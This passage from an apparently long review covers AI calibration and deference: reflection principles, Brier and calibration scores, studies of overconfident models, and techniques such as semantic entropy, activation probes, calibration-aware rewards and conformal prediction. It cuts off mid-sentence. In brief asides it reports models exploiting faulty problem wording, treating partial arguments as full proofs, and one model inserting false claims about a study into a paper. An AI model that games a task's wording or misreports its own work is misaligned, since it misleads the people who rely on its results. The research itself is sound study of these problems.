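*The Humility Heuristic* (Skipper 2020) proposes another possible sign to look for, which is whether an adviser admits what they don't know. A novice can test an AI system for this by asking it questions that nobody could answer. A definite answer reveals a fault, but an admission of ignorance is weaker evidence, because developers can train a model to write humble phrases.

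### Adopting an expert's probability

So far the AI has answered only yes or no. When an expert gives a probability instead, the simplest way to defer is to adopt it. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the listener becomes 70% confident of rain. Philosophers write this rule as

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

Here H is any claim, and P is the listener's probability once she learns the expert's. Such rules are called Reflection principles.

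*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) considers experts who are "modest", meaning less than certain that they are worth deferring to. If an expert is modest, the standard rule for deference contradicts itself when applied to every claim.

For example, suppose a user decides to defer to whichever of two systems, A and B, is more reliable. A is more reliable, but it assigns only an 80% probability to that claim. Once the user learns that A is more reliable, she should be certain of it. But her rule also requires her to adopt all of A's probabilities, including its 80% for that same claim.

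A common repair is to take the expert's probability only after supposing that the expert, too, has learned that it is the one to defer to:

P(H | A is the expert) = A's probability for H, given that A is the expert

If A learned that it was more reliable, its 80% would become 100%, and the contradiction would disappear. Dorst and colleagues show that this version is too weak, because it lets someone defer to a source she regards as an anti-expert.

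Suppose that the more reliable of two systems, A and B, always gives a 90% probability to the other being more reliable. The user knows, then, that the better system always favours the wrong answer to the question of which is better. But given the information that a particular system is better, both that system and the user would be certain of it. She therefore satisfies the repaired rule and counts as deferring to the better system, even though she knows that it is misleading on this question.

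Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the person's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. Their standard for an expert lies between the two earlier rules, one of which is too strict and the other too weak.

On this account, a user may defer to an adviser without copying the adviser's numbers. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on this work, gives the example of an adviser who is overconfident when she says 75%, though it is still better to let her decide. It also allows a person to trust an adviser on one question and not on others.

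A drug example can show how this works. Suppose that an AI system gives one of three probabilities that a combination is safe, each equally often:

| System's probability | Share that are actually safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |

Without the system, a user who knows only the overall share of safe combinations would give each one about a 58% chance of being safe. If she requires at least 72%, she would refuse them all. Under the same requirement, the system would accept the combinations it rates at 75% and 90%. Accepting those rated at 75% is a slight mistake, because only 70% of them are safe, but the benefit of accepting those rated at 90% is much larger than the loss. Whatever minimum she sets, she can expect to do at least as well by letting the system decide as by deciding without it.

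If she sees the system's figure first and knows its record, she can do even better by treating 75% as 70%. This supports the total-evidence view, because she improves on the system's answer by using something else she knows.

High stakes can change the result. If the system said 99% where it now says 90%, and still only 95% of those combinations were safe, a user who required a 97% chance of safety would be better off refusing them than letting the system decide. An overconfident system can therefore be unsuitable for dangerous decisions but still useful for minor ones. How often current models are overconfident has to be measured.

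### Expert or instrument?

Some philosophers, including Boisseau (2026), reject the comparison with human experts altogether. Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend it in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. In their view, AI is unusual in that it may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

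The dispute affects what evidence a user should ask for. A thermometer only needs testing against known temperatures, but trusting a human expert also requires evidence of honesty. A language model needs testing like an instrument, but its answers can flatter the user, so the user also needs evidence of something like honesty.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that AI systems can't be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They suggest that a person who properly uses an AI system can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. The woman would then defer to a pharmacist working with an AI system, not to the system alone.

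This proposal has trouble meeting Koskinen's requirement that someone understand the work and answer for it. She considers treating the person and the AI as a single extended agent, with the person taking responsibility for the whole. But the person still can't see how the AI reaches its results, so she doubts that this fits the accepted view of how trust works in science.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn, and avoids attributing strong agency to them. She still sees new responsibilities for scientists who delegate inference to them.

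The pharmacist can take responsibility for part of the process. She can explain why she chose the system, what testing it has had on rare interactions, and whether she told it about the fainting. If the half dose proved harmful, the woman could hold the pharmacist to account for those decisions. But the pharmacist and the developer might both be unable to explain why the system recommended half the usual dose.

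## Whether stated confidence matches results

Suppose the AI system had told the woman it was 95% sure the half dose was safe. That figure is its stated confidence, the probability a model writes when asked how sure it is. To test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, researchers ask it many questions, record its stated confidence in each answer, and mark the answers.

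### Calibration and discrimination

A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with results, so that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. It discriminates if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. Imagine four systems that each answer 70 out of 100 drug questions correctly:

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
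|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | Yes | No |
| 99% for the 70 right answers, 90% for the 30 wrong ones | No | Perfectly |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | Yes | Partly |
| 95% for every answer | No | No |

For the system that always states 70%, the stated confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't show a pharmacist which answers to check. The system that states 99% or 90% is more useful to her once she has seen from its record that every answer rated at 90% is wrong, because she can reject those answers. A patient who sees only one answer, rated at 90%, would think it was probably right.

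### Three ways to score confidence

The Brier score measures how far each stated probability p was from the result y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. If a model's real chance of being right is q, its expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the model's stated confidence, p, equals its actual chance of being right, q, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The score's weakness is that it also includes the term q(1 − q), which depends on the questions and the model's ability, not on its stated confidence. This term is largest when the model is right half the time. Two equally well-calibrated models can therefore have very different Brier scores.

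Expected calibration error is computed by grouping answers into bands of stated confidence, such as 70% to 79%, and finding the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The gaps are then averaged, with more weight given to bands with more answers. The result depends on where the bands begin and end, and the gap in a band with few answers is unreliable. Opposite errors within a band can also cancel out. Suppose a system states 75% confidence for 100 answers about common drug combinations, of which 95 are right, and for 100 about rare ones, of which 55 are right. Its calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on questions about rare combinations, like the woman's.

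AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

For the four imaginary systems, using bands of ten percentage points, the measures give:

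| Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% or 90% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 90% or 40% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Always 95% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The system whose confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones has a worse Brier score than the system that always states 70% confidence. Anyone choosing between them needs to know which measure suits their purpose.

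### One hundred open conjectures

Mathematicians who use AI on unsolved problems would like to know in advance which ones it can solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could predict this. In August 2026 they asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. They also asked that half be fairly well known, so that the list would not consist only of easy, neglected problems.

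The model gave each conjecture a probability between 50% and 99%. Several copies of the model then worked on the conjectures in parallel until 1 September, with access to web search and mathematical software.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had found itself while compiling the list. The other five had faulty wording. For two of these, the model's answers exploited a missing condition and didn't solve the problem mathematicians had in mind.

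On the remaining 87, the average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, or 10.3%. The proof-checking program Lean accepted all nine, although some of the proofs take certain geometric facts as assumptions. The results by confidence band were:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
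| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model was overconfident in every band, and its calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored

0.103 × 0.897 ≈ 0.093

Assigning 10.3% to all 87 cases would have produced far better probabilities than the model's individual forecasts, although nobody could have known that figure in advance.

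That single number would have been useless for choosing which conjectures to work on, whereas the model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. This means that when each of the nine solved conjectures is paired with each of the 78 unsolved ones, the solved one had the higher forecast in about 71% of pairs, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time to look at only 17 would have found four solutions by following the ratings, compared with about two by choosing at random.

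Correcting the forecasts would also have made them reasonable probabilities. Replacing each forecast with the share of conjectures solved in its band lowers the Brier score to about 0.083, slightly better than forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture. This correction uses the results of these same conjectures, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

According to Khaitan and colleagues, high forecasts often reflected a real mathematical structure that the model could use, but the model repeatedly treated a plausible simplification as a full proof. For instance, it reduced the conjecture it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. A promising approach makes success more likely, which would explain why the ranking was somewhat informative. But most promising approaches to open problems still fail, so the probabilities were much too high.

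The evidence that the model was overconfident is stronger than the evidence that its ratings ranked the conjectures usefully. The 95% confidence interval for the share solved runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below even the lowest forecast. But the AUROC depends on only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such groups, in a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91. That range includes 0.5, so the ranking may have been luck. The paper also doesn't report how much effort the model spent on each conjecture. If it spent more on those it rated highly, that alone could have made its ratings look informative.

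The model also chose the conjectures, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will pick some that are harder than they look. The study therefore can't show how the model would rate problems that a mathematician gave it, or whether its forecasts below 50% would be accurate. It covers one model and one field, and no mathematicians made forecasts for comparison.

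### Accuracy and calibration in ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider but older comparison. Its benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers keep private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Fifty concern moving objects, 50 are precise calculations, 50 ask for particular words from well-known books, and the last 50 have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability for each answer.

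With four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time can expect a Brier score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five models did worse than this, and the table lists them below the two best models and the one person who took the test. The last column shows roughly what each would have scored by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier score if confidence never varied |
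|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

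The q(1 − q) term partly explains the scores that are worse than a random guesser's. A guesser is wrong three times out of four, so its results are easy to predict. The last column gives a fairer comparison, against a constant confidence figure. The confidence stated by Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat better than that, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 it was about the same. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. It mostly stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

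The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. It was nearly seven points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, but the two tied on the Brier score, and Opus had the lower calibration error. The difference in calibration error is no larger than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. A clearer example is GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar accuracy (75.8% and 74.5%) but calibration errors of 0.076 and 0.141.

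On the unknowable questions, the best models usually stated about 25% confidence, as a careful guesser would. This was slightly underconfident, because more than a quarter of their answers were right.

The human tester had the lowest calibration error, but was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Developers have also released several generations of models since those tested.

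### When wrong answers come with high confidence

Users are most at risk from wrong answers stated with high confidence. Sánchez, whose questions about invented financial records were described earlier as a test of long tasks, also asked the six models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. He used 41 questions, three times each. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence. They stated 80 or more for 120 of these (72%) and less than 50 for 15. None of the models abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining.

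The 72% may be too high because the grading program accepted an answer only if it contained an expected phrase or number, so it could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the key had "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, done partly by an automated system, the share fell to about 50%.

Even a perfectly calibrated system can make many of its errors at high confidence. If it states 95% confidence for 900 answers and 50% for another 100, it gets 45 of the 900 and 50 of the 100 wrong, so about 47% of its errors come at 95% confidence. Judging calibration requires finding what share of the confident answers are wrong.

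Sánchez also reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, it stated confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. A user could hardly have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better under the same conditions. It stated 90 or more for 97 answers, averaging 94.5, and 95% of those were right. It stated between 80 and 89 for another 20, of which 65% were right. Better grading would probably narrow the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy, because the grading program's mistakes were mostly correct answers marked wrong.

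A single confidence figure for a whole answer can also hide differences between its parts. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez prepare the paper, it gave him accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study, in much the same tone. In the woman's case, a confidence of 95% could refer to the dose, the paragraph about liver enzymes or both.

### Will more capable models become calibrated?

Judging one's own answers is a skill, so this problem may disappear as models improve, and some evidence supports that. *ConfidenceBench* found that the larger models from Anthropic and Google had better Brier scores than the smaller models released alongside them. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were AI-generated. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage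 points. Among those tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5 was underconfident by about six points.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict whether they would complete computer tasks such as configuring a server. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, compared with 22 and 38 points for two small models. On harder tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

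Psychologists had already found this pattern in people and named it the hard–easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in 11 AI models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. One of the tests, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asks it to guess the age at which that person will die and state the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables provide the true chance. When guesses had to be within one year, the models stated an average of 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, they stated about 81%, but the true chance was 92%.

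The hard–easy effect suggests that a model can become better calibrated on a test without becoming better at judging its own answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) observed this in small models, whose typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence.

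Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to every answer, and its accuracy on a test rises from 60% to 90%. Its calibration error falls from 0.3 to zero, although its stated confidence hasn't changed. If users then bring it harder questions, on which it is right 60% of the time, the error returns to 0.3. Users are likely to do this, because a more capable model makes more questions worth asking.

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit this description. It was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits, but its confident answers about financial records were overconfident by about 16 points. The Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points on open conjectures. Grading errors and the choice of problems inflate the last two figures, and the tests differ in more than difficulty. But a user who had seen only the portrait result would have had no warning of the other two.

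Overconfidence can depend more on the type of question than on the model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared models that judge whether text contains a hallucination. Among the models designed to make such decisions, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model 15%. Two of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the specialised models. On one type of hallucination, one of the GPT-6 models was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%.

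In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

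Barkan and colleagues also offered the models a series of tasks that earned them a dollar for each success and lost them a dollar for each failure. They chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve. The models' decisions made sense given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so many models accepted tasks they should have declined. Some learned from failure to decline more often, which greatly increased their profits, but all of them remained overconfident.

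By contrast, some recent models can judge very well how familiar they are with an author. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of an unsigned text, and separately asked how well they knew various authors. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it claimed to know well, but fewer than 2% of texts by authors it claimed not to know at all. A model may find it easier to tell whether it has read much of someone's writing than whether an untested approach will lead to a proof.

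More reasoning before answering helps on some tests. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the average calibration error on LifeEval was 0.037 for models designed to reason at length and 0.150 for the others. The reasoning models also stated their confidence more precisely, whereas the others rounded 91% of their figures to a multiple of five. But the two groups differed in more than reasoning, so varying the reasoning effort of a single model is a better test. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort it was 0.121, and the difference between the standard and high settings was well within the variation between runs.

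On longer tasks, reasoning may not help models predict their own success. Barkan and colleagues asked models to keep updating their forecasts of success while fixing software bugs over many steps. The reasoning models' forecasts were no better than those of the other models, and several models became more overconfident as they worked. They had more information at each step, but may also have kept using an approach that was not working.

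Overconfidence remains common in capable models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a difficult set of questions. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by 10 points, and the worst by nearly 60. Developers can train models specifically for calibration, so calibration could improve without gains in general capability. Ordinary training may work against this effort if, as Michael and colleagues suggest, users prefer confident answers and rate them more highly.

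Very high confidence is also hard to test, however capable the model is. Suppose a future system told the woman it was 99.9% sure her two drugs were safe together. By the same rule as for the pharmacist's clean checks, testers would need about 3,000 such answers without an error to support that figure. For rare drug combinations, there may not be enough patient records to check that many.

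## Methods for getting a model to report its uncertainty

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is, compare several of its answers to the same question, read the activity inside its network, train it to state better probabilities, or have it return a set of possible answers instead of one. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and miss different errors.

### Asking for a number

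Anyone can ask a model for its confidence, but the model writes that number in the same way as it writes everything else. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that training on text teaches a model the way people talk when they feel sure, but not whether those people turn out to be right. (Their company develops an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in the argument.)

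A model may hold better information about its own accuracy than it reports. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar looked for such information in three families of small models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar had the models answer each question 50 times to find their real success rate, then searched for a direction in this space that tracked it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations' position along this direction correlated at 0.80 with the success rate, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

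A second direction tracked the confidence that the models stated when asked. Its cosine similarity with the accuracy direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. Two random directions in such a space are also nearly always close to right angles, so the accuracy signal and stated confidence had little more in common than chance would produce. Stated confidence may still be useful, because readings along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

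When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were slightly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, they were partly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Asking for confidence separately may therefore help.

Miao and Ungar then tried to correct the stated number by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They prompted a model to sound more or less confident about the same question, and subtracted its average activations in the unconfident replies from those in the confident ones. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. The model solved the problems in a separate run, so steering did not change its ability to solve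 them.

To make the number accurate, they estimated the success rate for each question from the activations and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. This reduced the calibration error on mathematics problems by a factor of between 3.4 and 10.6:

| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
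| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Each steered figure is an average over 50 replies. The method needs access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial model don't have. Nobody knows whether the two directions are equally separate in much larger models. A developer could also skip the steering and show users the estimate itself.

### Comparing several answers

A model that doesn't know a fact may give a different answer each time. When researchers repeatedly asked one model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test:

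1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Have a language model group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "take half the dose" goes with "cut the dose by 50%".
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose six of ten answers to the woman's question recommend half the usual antifungal dose, three recommend a quarter, and one advises against the drug. The entropy is then

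−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy of ten answers is zero if they all mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. A similar measure based only on wording scored 0.691. Semantic entropy can be calculated for questions whose answers nobody knows, and it doesn't need access to activations. But the method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, which caused a false alarm.

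Consistent errors are a more serious problem. If a model has learned from an outdated reference work that half the dose is safe, it may give that answer ten times out of ten. The entropy is zero, as it would be for a correct answer that the model has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method doesn't help with such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They counted an error as consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were consistent. The low scores follow partly from the definition, since consistent errors have almost no entropy and even correct answers vary a little. But larger models made far fewer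 inconsistent errors and about as many consistent ones, so the method would catch a smaller share of their errors.

The share of errors that are missed in this way varies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of one small model's hallucinations. An error can also make later ones harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that, in small Qwen models, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for fabricated claims that directly followed another fabrication. If this holds more widely, a model that gets the dose wrong could then write a wrong but stable paragraph about liver enzymes.

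Newer tests have been less favourable to the method overall. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combined it with 30 other features, though the researchers were testing their own detector. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler measure, the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This measure was worse on average than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in three models that reason at length, even with eight answers per question.

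Del and colleagues found that combining agreement between answers with the model's average stated confidence, weighted equally, worked better than using either alone. If two answers agree and the model states 90% for both, the combined score is 0.95. If they disagree, the score falls to 0.70. With only two answers per question, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 in mathematics, from 0.74 to 0.80 in science and from 0.69 to 0.75 in the humanities, compared with asking once for a number. The score is useful for ranking answers, but it isn't a probability, and it stays high when the model repeats the same error with high confidence.

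### Reading internal activations

Miao and Ungar found their accuracy signal with a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something from a network's activations. To build one, researchers collect questions with known answers, record the network's activations as it reads or answers each question, and mark its answers right or wrong. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted total is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Using the probe on a new question takes very little computation.

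In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each model would answer trivia questions correctly, using activations recorded after the model had read the question and before it began its answer. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' own stated predictions did. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe's score was usually low.

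Mathematics was harder, according to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which summarises the same research. One likely reason is that a model may not settle on an approach until well into its reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76, so the activations contained some signal that the linear probe missed. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found that probes had no consistent advantage over other measures of confidence in six code-writing models.

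Probes detect consistent errors better than semantic entropy does, but they still miss many. Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 for probes on consistent errors, and between 0.86 and 0.96 on inconsistent ones. If a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, its activations may look much the same as when it recalls a fact.

A second model can help, because it may not have learned the same falsehood. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answers through a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The method would help less with a mistake in a reference work that both models were trained on.

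A probe also inherits the faults of its answer key, so if a pharmacist marked the training answers, it would learn her mistakes too.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability p with each answer and subtracted the squared error that the Brier score uses:

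reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer stated at 90% earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it is right and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its expected score is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.27 for stating 90%. The first term grows with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

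The reward includes correctness because a model trained only to minimise the squared error could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns zero, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that a deliberately wrong answer is never worthwhile with the squared error, but can be with the logarithmic penalty, another common way to score probabilities. With that penalty, the same honest attempt would earn about −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

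They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions about passages of text, some with the relevant passages removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
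| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a probe supplying the confidence | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions with hardly any loss of accuracy. On other subjects, it reduced the error to 0.21, which is less than half the error after ordinary training but still large. The probe's calibration was nearly as good on familiar questions but carried over to other subjects much less well. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error on familiar questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

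A follow-up, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026), found a weakness in this kind of training. Before training, each of the three models tested stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so if a model states 30% confidence once in 1,000 answers, it gets very little feedback on whether 30% would have been better.

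When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward, the model's calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly switched from one usual confidence level to another. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers for each target, learning the reasoning only from the correct ones.

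With this preparation, Damani's reward produced a calibration error of 0.09 instead of 0.14 on mathematics, and 0.18 instead of 0.31 on other subjects. The gap in calibration error between familiar and unfamiliar subjects therefore shrank but remained. Accuracy rose slightly.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%. Vandeventer and colleagues want models used for important decisions to offer such a guarantee and to abstain when there is too little evidence.

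Suppose a pharmacist has 99 drug questions with known answers. For each question, the model divides its probability among several possible answers. She scores each question as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. She then takes the 90th smallest score as her cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, she keeps every answer to a new question that scores 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. For the woman's question, the model might give 70% to "safe at half the dose", 20% to "unsafe at any dose" and 10% to "safe at the full dose". The set then contains the first two answers, so the woman learns that the combination may be unsafe at any dose, which she would not have learned from the most probable answer alone.

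The cut-off is the 90th score because the new question brings the total from 99 to 100. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in those cases the set includes the right answer. With n questions in place of the 99, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up.

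This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model produces larger sets, sometimes so large that they are useless. Very high coverage requires many more questions. For 99% coverage, the pharmacist would have to use the largest of her 99 scores. For 99.9%, she would need at least 999 questions. With fewer, her sets would have to include every possible answer.

The guarantee is also an average. Suppose 95% of questions are about common drug pairs, and their sets contain the right answer 92% of the time, while for rare pairs the figure is 52%. The overall coverage is

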